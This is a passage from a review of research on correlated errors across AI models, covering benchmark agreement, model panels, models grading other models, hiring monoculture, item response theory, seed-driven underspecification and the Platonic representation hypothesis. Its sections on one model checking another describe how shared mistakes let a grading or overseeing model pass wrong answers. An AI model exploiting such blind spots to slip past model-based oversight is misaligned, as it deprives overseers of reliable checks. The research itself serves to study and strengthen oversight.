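HELM's 60% figure is better known, but its questions have only three wrong options each, while most of those on Hugging Face have nine. Two models that both answer wrongly are therefore more likely to agree by chance on HELM. On a scale where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is complete agreement, the figures are about 40% for HELM and 34% for Hugging Face, so the two results are quite similar.

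However, random choice is a low baseline. A well-written question usually has one wrong option that is more plausible than the others, and even unrelated models might choose it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

Some pairs of models agreed far more than others. Two Meta models agreed on 97% of their joint errors, which is unsurprising because one extends a close relative of the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87%, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. If the two have an undisclosed connection, counting developers overstates the variety of models on the market.

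Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture agreed more often. On HELM, having the same developer raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5 points. Agreement was highest when both models were accurate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will match, by being both right or both wrong, on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. An existing measure, called error consistency, corrects for this:

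(observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches)

If the two models match on 91% of questions, their score is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues changed the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability a model gives each option, rather than only its final choice. More capable models made more similar mistakes by this measure too.

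These results are consistent with better models making fewer joint errors in total. If two models' error rates each fall from 10% to 5% while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.5, their joint error rate falls from 3.7% to 2.6%. But the share of each model's errors that the other also makes, and so cannot catch, rises from 37% to about 53%.

### How many independent votes?

The same problem affects panels of several models. One way to express it is the effective number of voters, which comes from survey statistics. For k voters with an average error correlation of φ, it is

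k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models judged whether one sentence implies another, on 1,000 examples each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent voters. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

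This number describes how redundant the votes are. It does not directly give the panel's accuracy, which Kohli measured separately. The panel agreed with the human majority on 72.0% of the examples, while the best single model scored 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. But someone without labelled examples would not know which model was best, so a panel may be the safer choice.

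On the first dataset, all nine models gave the same answer for 319 examples, and 29 of those answers were wrong. If the errors had been independent, all nine models would have been wrong on fewer than one example in 1,000. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found similar redundancy among 17 models that answer questions about pictures. By a different formula, the 17 models were worth 2.86 independent voters on the main benchmark and between 2.5 and 3.6 across three benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.67 between models from the same family and 0.53 between those from different families.

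Five of the 17 models belonged to one family, which gave that family five votes. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it. Bugaud then gave each family a single vote. This recovered about a third of the lost accuracy on those questions, but it also gave more weight to families with weak models, and the losses on easier questions cancelled the gain. Versions that also took each family's accuracy into account did slightly better than ordinary voting.

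### Forecasts and open-ended answers

Some of the highest reported correlations are harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and excluding questions whose answers had probably appeared in the training data made little difference. Spiro compares these correlations with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

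Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every forecaster's error includes the same outcome, which alone makes the errors correlate. Suppose half of the events happen and two people make random forecasts that average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They share no information or bias, but their errors correlate at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. The human figures come from other research, so they may not be directly comparable with the models' figures. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared error.

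Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues had 47 people compare ten models' answers to 62 questions with reference answers that experts had approved (*Response drift across frontier large language models*, July 2026). Across the questions, the scores of eight models, including ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek, had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. The scores of the other two, Claude and Gemini, correlated at only 0.12, and neither correlated above 0.20 with any of the eight.

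This is an exception to the general pattern, but an answer scored badly if it differed from the reference answer, even if it was correct. The correlation of 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's scores may therefore not mean that they were wrong on different questions. With only 62 questions, the true correlation could also be as high as about 0.36.

*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculations, each with one correct answer. Correlations between models were moderate, at about 0.40 to 0.65, and models that failed on the same question often made different kinds of error. One question asked for the balance after 18 months on $50,000 at 5% interest, compounded weekly. The right answer was $53,892.27. ChatGPT-5 gave $53,908.65, Claude $53,906.50 and DeepSeek $53,890.45. All three were wrong, but their answers differed, so comparing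 them would have revealed an error.

### One model checking another

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. If the grader makes the same mistake, it marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues measured the effect by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the grader's developer. It also lowered the scores of more accurate models, because the key marked their right answers wrong whenever the grader's own answer was wrong.

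Goel and colleagues asked nine models to grade the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of the answers from a more accurate Llama model.

An obvious remedy is to use a grader from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested a simple version of this with 15 open models from five families. They had each model judge whether claims were true, and counted the false claims that both models in a pair accepted. They read most of the judgements with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal state whether a claim is true.

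With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another kind of probe, the correlation was also lower for different-family pairs, but the share was higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

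The formula for joint errors explains how this can happen. Correlation accounted for only about half of the falsehoods that both models accepted, and the rest would have occurred even with independent errors. A less accurate partner can also cancel the benefit of a lower correlation. In the earlier example, one model is wrong on 10% of questions and its partner on 5%, and with a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 2.9%. Replacing the partner with a model from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26, but if the new partner is wrong on 8% of questions, the joint error rate is still 2.9%.

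Gorbett and colleagues found that accuracy made more difference. Using probes instead of the models' own yes-or-no answers reduced the share of falsehoods that both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, although the probes' errors were at least as correlated. Accuracy therefore matters as well as family when choosing a checker.

They also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by asking both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses the shared error if both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

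### Algorithmic monoculture

Shared errors can also harm people who depend on several separate decisions. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. A job applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can normally try another, but that helps little if every employer's software makes the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with 20 language models that rated real CVs against job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews (0.75²⁰). With the models' ratings, about 20% received none, even when the firms used different models. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the figure does not measure wrongful rejections.

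When each firm could hire only one person, firms that all used the same model hired fewer of the applicants whom people had rated highest. But the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because the same few people received most of the offers and could choose among them. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms did best with each developer's latest model. Those models were more correlated than a random selection, but as with graders, their higher accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

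### Choosing and training models for different errors

Choosing models by how they write, rather than by who made them, may give more variety. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to measure how much structure two models' answers shared, since similar texts compress better together. After correcting for the answers' length and characters, they found that models whose answers shared less structure were somewhat less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Differences in the answers' meaning did not predict this once they had accounted for structure.

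Tieman and Markou then used the measure to choose groups of five models. Under majority voting, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers and slightly more right answers than other groups of similar accuracy. A group gave no answer unless at least three models agreed, so part of the improvement came from leaving more questions unanswered.

In theory, models trained to make different mistakes could fail together even less often than independent models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a result by Littlewood and Miller that shows this for deliberately different methods. One method must do well where the other does badly, so that their errors are negatively correlated. With error rates of 10% and 5%, a correlation of just −0.08 would eliminate joint errors.

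In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study how independent training can make models' errors when all the models learn from one dataset. This depends on the cause of each error, which is sometimes a random choice made during training, such as the starting weights. If such choices lead a model to get a case wrong in 20% of training runs on the same data, five runs will all get it wrong about 0.03% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that repeated runs help in this way if the learning algorithm is replicable, meaning that it usually produces the same rule from different samples when its random choices stay the same.

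Repeated training runs on the same sample cannot make up for missing data. Suppose 1% of loan applicants belong to a group that is creditworthy for an unusual reason. A random sample of 100 past applicants has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group, and every model trained on it may then reject the whole group. Reducing that chance to 1% takes a sample of about 460. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data.

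Repeated runs also fail if the learner's bias leads every run to the same rule, as happened with the noisy cue in Shah's experiments. Wiedeman and Wang reduced transfer, which is evidence that training can reduce shared weaknesses, but only for errors that an attacker deliberately causes.

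## Do shared errors come from shared biases, shared data or hard questions?

Two unrelated models will miss many of the same questions if some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard, and each model is right on 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones. Each is then wrong on 30% of the whole test. If their errors were independent across the test, both would be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the questions. They are both wrong on 13%, because each makes most of its errors on the hard half. Their errors therefore have a correlation of about 0.19 without any shared biases or training data.

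The measures that Kim, Goel and their colleagues used treat all questions as equally hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much of the reported agreement remains after accounting for how hard the questions are.

### Estimating difficulty

They used item response theory, a method from exam research that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of the people answering them from the same table of results. The probability that model j gets item i right is

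Φ(aᵢ × θⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, and the number a measures how much ability matters for that item. Φ is a standard curve that turns any number into a probability. A model with an ability of 0 is right Φ(0) = 50% of the time on an item with a d of 0, and Φ(1.28) = 90% of the time on an item with a d of 1.28. If a is 1 for both items, a model with an ability of 1 is right 84% and 99% of the time on them.

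This formula is the null model, the assumption about how much independent systems would agree. After fitting it, Jo and colleagues subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If these differences are positively correlated between two models, the models agree more than their ability and the questions' difficulty predict.

They analysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the formula could also account for wrong options that many models tend to choose. When they gave every item the same difficulty, the models looked strongly correlated, as in the earlier studies. When difficulty could vary, the correlations shrank sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

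This changes the explanation for the overlap but doesn't change how large it is. A second model that misses the same questions as the first is still a poor check on it, whether the cause is a shared bias or hard questions.

### When a shared bias looks like difficulty

Jo and colleagues then trained 57 models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees. When they analysed the forests alone, the remaining correlations were little more than noise, as if the forests made errors independently. When they added logistic regressions, neural networks and 25 artificial models whose answers were right at random, the forests' errors looked correlated, although the forests' answers had not changed. OpenAI's models also looked independent when analysed alone and correlated when analysed with other developers' models.

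For example, suppose ten shape learners all misclassify the red circle. If we analyse only those ten, we would estimate that the red circle is extremely hard and predict all ten errors, leaving no agreement to explain. If we add ten colour learners that classify it correctly, the estimated chance of a correct answer rises to about 50%. The shape learners are now wrong more often than predicted, and on the same item, so their errors correlate.

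The artificial models could also distort the estimate in the opposite direction. They do equally well on every item, so including them makes hard items look easier than they are for any real learner. Some agreement caused by difficulty would then look like evidence of a shared bias. A good comparison group needs learners that have different biases but still do worse on hard items.

The small correlations on HELM therefore have two possible explanations, and Jo and colleagues could not tell which is right. The models may have little in common beyond doing badly on the same hard questions, or they may be so alike that their shared bias shows up as question difficulty in the analysis.

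They also proved that a rich enough null model can explain any correlation. With three models, there are eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers to a question. Suppose each question has a hidden type that fixes the pattern, such as "only the first model is right". The type determines all three results, so no correlation remains once we know it. The same construction works for any number of models. When Jo and colleagues gave each model up to 64 separate abilities instead of one, the remaining correlations on both leaderboards fell towards zero.

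A researcher therefore has to decide on other grounds which causes of agreement the null model should include. With two abilities per model, the models on the Hugging Face leaderboard formed two clusters. These tended to match the models' developers and families, but not their overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of real monoculture, though models with a common origin usually share both design and data.

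Tieman and Markou allowed for differences between questions in another way. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 models' wrong answers to estimate how often the pair's wrong answers should match. After accounting for this baseline, they found that models which write less alike share fewer wrong answers, with an average correlation of about −0.22. However, a bias common to all 38 models would also raise the baseline, so this method can detect only biases that some models share more than others.

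Experiments that change one possible cause at a time are less dependent on the choice of null model.

### Changing only the random numbers

The smallest change is to repeat the training with a different seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights and the order of examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different rules that do equally well on held-out data.

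They contrast this with cases in which the wrong rule scores best on the training data. In one such case, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions that they considered cancerous. A network had to use the ink to get the best possible score, so we would expect identically trained networks to share the fault. But if several rules score equally well on the data, networks that differ only in their random seeds can end up with different faults.

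D'Amour and colleagues compared networks on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show familiar objects in more varied settings:

| Networks | Test pictures | Average accuracy | Pictures on which two networks disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 copies of ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.9% | 16.0% |
| 50 copies of ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 25.9% | 50.9% |
| 30 copies of a larger network, pretrained once | ImageNet | 86.2% | 6.4% |
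| 30 copies of a larger network, pretrained once | ObjectNet | 52.0% | 25.3% |

The networks disagreed far more on the unfamiliar pictures, but they still shared many errors. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave the same label to 49.1% of the ObjectNet pictures, and both can have been right on at most 25.9%, so they must have given the same wrong label to at least 23%. That is nearly a third of each network's errors. The same calculation for ImageNet gives at least 8% of the pictures, or about a third of the errors.

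McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found a sharper contrast in language in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which word overlap is a shortcut. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On held-out MNLI pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The earlier finding that BERT got none of these pairs right was therefore partly luck, and another run might have got more than half right.

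Yet all 100 copies misclassified the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary test pairs, about a third of each copy's errors. These shared errors seem to have several causes. Some pairs arguably have the wrong label in the dataset, some require knowledge such as the length of a forearm, and some have the high word overlap that triggers the shortcut. It is unclear why every copy also denied that "Clearly, yes" implies "Obviously, the answer is yes".

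McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many sets of weights that do equally well on MNLI, and that BERT's bias is too weak to favour one of them. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of their 100 copies of BERT, which found that the copies that rely on word overlap and those that use grammar lie in separate regions of the space of possible weights.

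The pretraining seed matters too. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times, fine-tuned each version 20 times on the task of identifying whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how strongly the models' gender associations for professions correlated with the actual share of women in them. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, although every model's accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%.

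Small differences between seeds can be misleading, because some runs score higher on a finite test by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but only about 0.21 points would have remained on an unlimited test. For the larger model, 2.08 of the 2.24 points would have remained. The range from 0% to 66% is far too wide to be due to chance.

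### Changing the design

In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) kept the data fixed and compared the order in which different networks learned to classify the same pictures. The order matters for errors because the pictures a network learns last are those it would still get wrong if training stopped earlier.

At most stages of training, either nearly all the networks of one design classified a given picture correctly or nearly all got it wrong. If they had learned independently, most pictures would have divided them. Hacohen and colleagues then scored each picture by how early networks of each design learned it, and compared the scores:

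| Learners compared | Training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 and AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.87 |
| Small convolutional network and AdaBoost | CIFAR-10 | 0.35 |
| The same two, with AdaBoost using a pretrained network's features | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 |

ResNet-50, which was much more accurate than AlexNet, first learned the pictures that AlexNet could learn and then learned others. AdaBoost, which is not a neural network, adds simple classifiers one at a time, each giving more weight to the examples that the earlier ones got wrong.

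The networks' order depends partly on something that neural networks share and AdaBoost lacks. If it depended only on how hard the pictures are, AdaBoost should have followed it too. AdaBoost's low accuracy might explain part of the difference, but the pretrained features made it much more accurate and the correlation fell further.

The shared learning order also depends on the data, though little on the particular training examples. Networks trained on different random parts of a collection learned a common set of test pictures in almost the same order. But the shared order disappeared when the researchers assigned labels at random, and it largely disappeared on artificial pictures of striped patches. The result for random labels fits a simplicity bias, because with random labels there is no simple rule for every network to learn first.

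All the ImageNet networks were convolutional, which limits the comparison. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), Michaelov, Levy and Bergen compared language models with less similar designs. They trained a transformer, a modern recurrent network called RWKV, and Mamba, with six seeds each. For each seed, all three designs were trained on the same text in the same order. After the first 80 of 4,000 training steps, the probabilities that any two models gave to words in new sentences correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across designs.

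That figure measures how closely the models agree on which words are probable, not how often they make the same errors. Any reasonable language model gives common words a high probability and rare words a low one, so the probabilities from even quite different models would correlate strongly. Michaelov and colleagues found that three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' probabilities: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how similar its meaning is to the context. The models may still differ in the remaining variation, which could include many of the cases that decide whether an answer is right.

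### Changing the developer

Commercial models come from different developers but have learned from much of the same web text. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked four of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether the script runs from right to left. The models answered 74.5% to 81.5% of the questions correctly.

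All four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the 3,000 questions. We would expect about five such cases if their errors were independent, but that estimate ignores that some questions are harder than others. In 137 of the 172, the models said a script had a feature that it lacks according to Fukui's database. The models also tended to misjudge the same features, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 across the ten features in their tendencies to say "yes" or "no" too often. They were less alike in which scripts they handled well, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.58.

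Fukui attributes the common pattern to the training text shared by all four models, in which outsiders often describe unfamiliar scripts as sacred, ancient or pictorial. That is plausible, but the study did not vary the training text. The pattern could also come from the models' broadly similar designs and training objectives, or from some features being harder to judge than others.

Some of the "errors" may also be correct answers. Of the 172 unanimous errors, 75 concern whether a script is used for religion, and Fukui acknowledges that "yes" is a reasonable answer for the Mongolian and Manchu scripts, which people used to copy Buddhist texts. Fukui removed this question and found that the common pattern remained, with 97 unanimous errors. But those 97 include "yes" answers to whether Arabic and hiragana use diacritics. Arabic can mark vowels with diacritics, and hiragana uses them to mark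 voiced consonants, so the four models may agree on these answers because the answer key is wrong.

Sometimes researchers can identify the shared mistake. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) compares guesses by Claude and Gemini models about how strongly each variable in a dataset predicts an outcome. The models' errors correlated at 0.96 to 0.99 over 34 guesses. One shared mistake was to confuse a variable's overall association with the outcome and its effect when the other variables stay the same. Removing this part of the error lowered the correlations on real datasets but not on a randomised test, so the confusion cannot be the only cause.

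### Is everything in the data?

James Betker (2023) argued in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". Betker, who had trained many image and text generators at OpenAI, wrote that models trained on the same dataset converge to the same behaviour if they have enough weights and training time, and that architecture and training algorithm affect only how efficiently they do so.

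The post reports experience rather than measurements, but several experiments partly support its claim. Different networks learned ImageNet in a similar order, and language models with three different designs gave similar probabilities. In Szegedy and colleagues' tests on digits, attacks transferred much better between networks that shared training data than between networks that shared an architecture.

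The 100 copies of BERT are harder to reconcile with the claim. They had the same data and design and almost the same starting point, yet their accuracy on subject-object swaps differed by up to 66 percentage points. Betker could reply that BERT was too small or trained too briefly to converge. The larger networks in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment did disagree less than ResNet-50, but they still disagreed on a quarter of the ObjectNet pictures, even though they all started from the same pretrained weights.

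The evidence better supports the claim if it is limited to inputs similar to the training data. On held-out MNLI pairs, any two copies of BERT gave the same label 93% of the time. MNLI contains few examples where word overlap and grammar point to different labels, so the data largely didn't determine how the models would handle such cases.

The best evidence of a shared bias is that different systems learn the same rule when the data fit several rules equally well. In Scimeca and colleagues' experiment, three designs all relied on colour, although the labels gave them no reason to prefer it. When training runs that differ only in their random seed disagree, as BERT's do on HANS, this indicates that the learner's bias is too weak to settle the question. Different designs can also share errors because of their training data.

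The bias and the data can also cause an error together. Either a different bias or better data would remove the shape learners' error on the red circle, so such errors can't be divided into a share due to each.

### An experiment to separate the causes

An experiment could separate these causes by training several kinds of learner on several unrelated datasets for the same task, with many random seeds for each combination. The learners should include some that are not neural networks, and all should reach similar accuracy, because error rates affect how much errors overlap. The researchers would record which wrong answer each system gave on ordinary test items and on items whose answers the training data don't determine.

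Researchers would also need a measure of difficulty that does not come from the systems under test, such as the error rates of people or of very different learners. They could then see whether a shared error occurs mainly in systems with the same design, mainly in systems trained on the same data, or in nearly every learner and in people. In the last case, the item is probably hard or mislabeled.

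The systems must also answer separately, because systems that see each other's work could copy mistakes even if their biases and training data differ.

Existing experiments cover only some of the combinations:

| Learners | Training data | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same design, different seeds | Same | Repeated training of ResNet-50 and BERT |
| Different designs | Same | Learning order, word probabilities, colour and shape cues |
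| Same design | Different samples from one source | Learning order, attacks on digit classifiers |
| Same or different designs | Different sources | Attacks on deepfake detectors |

Mamede and colleagues' study of deepfake detectors comes closest to the full experiment, because it trained every detector design on every set of fakes. But it measured deliberate attacks rather than ordinary mistakes, and it trained each combination only once.

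The largest gap in the evidence concerns language models trained on unrelated text. Michaelov and colleagues found the same phases of learning in models trained on two different collections, but both collections draw on the web, and the phases do not show whether the models make the same errors. Researchers could train some small models only on newspapers and others only on novels, then test them all on the same questions. This comparison would be much harder for commercial models, because few sources other than the web contain enough text to train one.

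## Do different networks arrive at the same internal representations?

If networks with different designs and training data form similar internal representations, shared errors are less surprising. Goel and colleagues cite an argument that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained for different purposes, and even on different kinds of data such as pictures and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and networks gradually learn about the world that produces them.

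### Comparing neighbours

Two networks can represent the same information with different numbers, so researchers usually compare which inputs have similar representations within each network. Huh and colleagues used a measure called mutual nearest neighbours. For each input, they found the k other inputs with the closest representations in each network, then calculated the share of these neighbours that the two networks had in common.

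Suppose two networks represent four animals. Network A mainly separates the dog family from the cat family, and network B mainly separates pets from wild animals:

| Animal | Neighbours in A, nearest first | Neighbours in B, nearest first |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Wolf, cat, lynx | Cat, wolf, lynx |
| Wolf | Dog, lynx, cat | Lynx, dog, cat |
| Cat | Lynx, dog, wolf | Dog, lynx, wolf |
| Lynx | Cat, wolf, dog | Wolf, cat, dog |

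With k = 1, the networks' nearest neighbours never match, so the score is 0. With k = 2, the pairs of nearest neighbours always match, so the score is 1. But each animal has only three possible neighbours, so pairs picked at random would score two thirds on average.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. They also gave pictures from Wikipedia to image networks and the captions to language models. Better language models had representations more similar to those of the image networks, but the similarity score reached only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong similarity.

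Another method is to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, with a small trained adapter between them. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi in which this worked for two networks trained on different photograph collections. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones.

### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. The first is the number of tasks. A network that only has to tell the dog family from the cat family doesn't need to represent whether an animal is wild, but a network that also has to tell wild animals from domestic ones must represent both distinctions. The more tasks a network learns, the fewer representations work for all of them. The second cause is capacity, because larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. The third is simplicity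 bias, which should lead large networks to the simplest of the many representations that fit. But simplicity bias can also make networks converge on something inaccurate, as with the noisy cue in Shah's experiments.

They also proved a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world, in which every event corresponds to exactly one picture and one sentence. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity that such a network gives to observations a and b approaches, apart from a constant,

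log(P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)))

The fraction is how many times more often a and b occur together than by chance. In this world it is the same for two pictures as for the two matching sentences, so a picture network and a text network learn the same similarities. But real captions leave out much of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions made the two kinds of model more alike.

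In this proof, the networks converge on a model of which things occur together. If cars usually appear with highways in both photographs and text, both networks will represent cars and highways as closely related and could then misclassify a car in a field.

### Does the similarity survive correction?

A common alternative to counting neighbours is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once. The score is 1 if one representation is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks get higher CKA scores even if they have nothing in common. For unrelated representations with d numbers each, tested on n inputs, the score grows roughly in proportion to d/n. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the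 other and report the highest score, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and found the score τ that only about 5% of shuffled comparisons exceeded. A real score s above τ then becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

and any lower score becomes 0. Before the correction, CKA with image networks had a correlation of 0.86 with how capable a language model was. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

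Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend. The CKA score expected by chance varies between layers, and τ tends to follow the layers where that chance score is highest, even if the best real match is elsewhere. For example, if a small model scores 0.50 with a τ of 0.20 and a large model scores 0.55 with a τ of 0.40, their corrected scores are 0.375 and 0.25, so the large model now seems less aligned.

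Shi and colleagues observed such a reversal in the LLaMA-1 family of language models, where the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the correction did not reverse the trend in any of four families.

This reopens the question of global convergence but doesn't settle it. Two of the model families had only three sizes. Results at a fixed layer also depended on a preprocessing step that limits extreme values. Without it, the trend in the BLOOMZ family reversed for both CKA, from 0.70 to −1.00, and neighbour overlap, from 0.84 to −0.92.

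Neighbour overlap also depends on the size of the collection. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that two models may give an item the same neighbour in a small collection because there is nothing closer. In a large one, an image model might match a photo of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photo's caption with one about the same make. With ten neighbours per item, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently, as networks A and B do.

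Shi and colleagues object that finding the same ten neighbours among 15 million items is a much stricter test than finding them among fewer. In their own experiments, overlap between image and language models also fell as the collection grew. It fell less between image models, and hardly at all between copies of one language model trained from different random seeds. Agreement on nearest neighbours therefore seems most stable between models that have the most in common.

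In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the contrast between neighbour overlap and CKA mixes two questions, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each model, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models shared. This measure covers the whole collection but ignores exact distances. Agreement remained after the correction and generally rose with the models' capacity. When they also required the distances to match, agreement weakened and the trend became flatter, both for neighbours and for spanning trees. They conclude that models converge much more on structure, meaning which items are related, than on geometry.

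Shi and colleagues agree that the trees overlap but doubt that this shows much global structure. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that image and language models shared. The new measure therefore mostly captures the same information as the local one.

### Natural and convergent abstractions

Researchers also disagree about what convergence would reveal about the world. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the idea that a short summary of a system is usually enough to predict its effects far away. For many purposes, for example, the temperature of a gas and a few other quantities can stand in for the details of its many molecules. According to LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, under the hypothesis these summaries are the concepts people typically use, and a wide variety of learners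 should arrive at roughly the same ones.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, makes the weaker claim that learners converge when they have similar data, face similar pressures and have few good solutions available, but may diverge when any of these changes. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast. But those shapes also depend on having a backbone, and squid, which have none, look very different. Networks might likewise share a concept partly because they share a design.

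The post's main example is the defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, which seemed to make a network's visual concepts more human. Later attacks broke most of that defence, so the example only weakly supports the hypothesis. One commenter on the post argues that the important pressures, to predict well and to use little time and memory, apply to almost every learner. If so, even learners with different senses should share many concepts.

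Both hypotheses predict that today's models will have similar representations, because their data and designs are similar. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related point about the Platonic hypothesis, that networks could converge on a statistical model of their observations without recovering the structure of reality. To distinguish the two hypotheses, researchers would have to change the data or the pressures on the models and see whether the representations stay the same.

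If convergence depends on similar training, several models could share a concept that works on familiar inputs and fails on others. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises this concern about the concept of "good", which might match the human concept in most situations but differ from it under strong optimisation.

### From similar representations to similar errors

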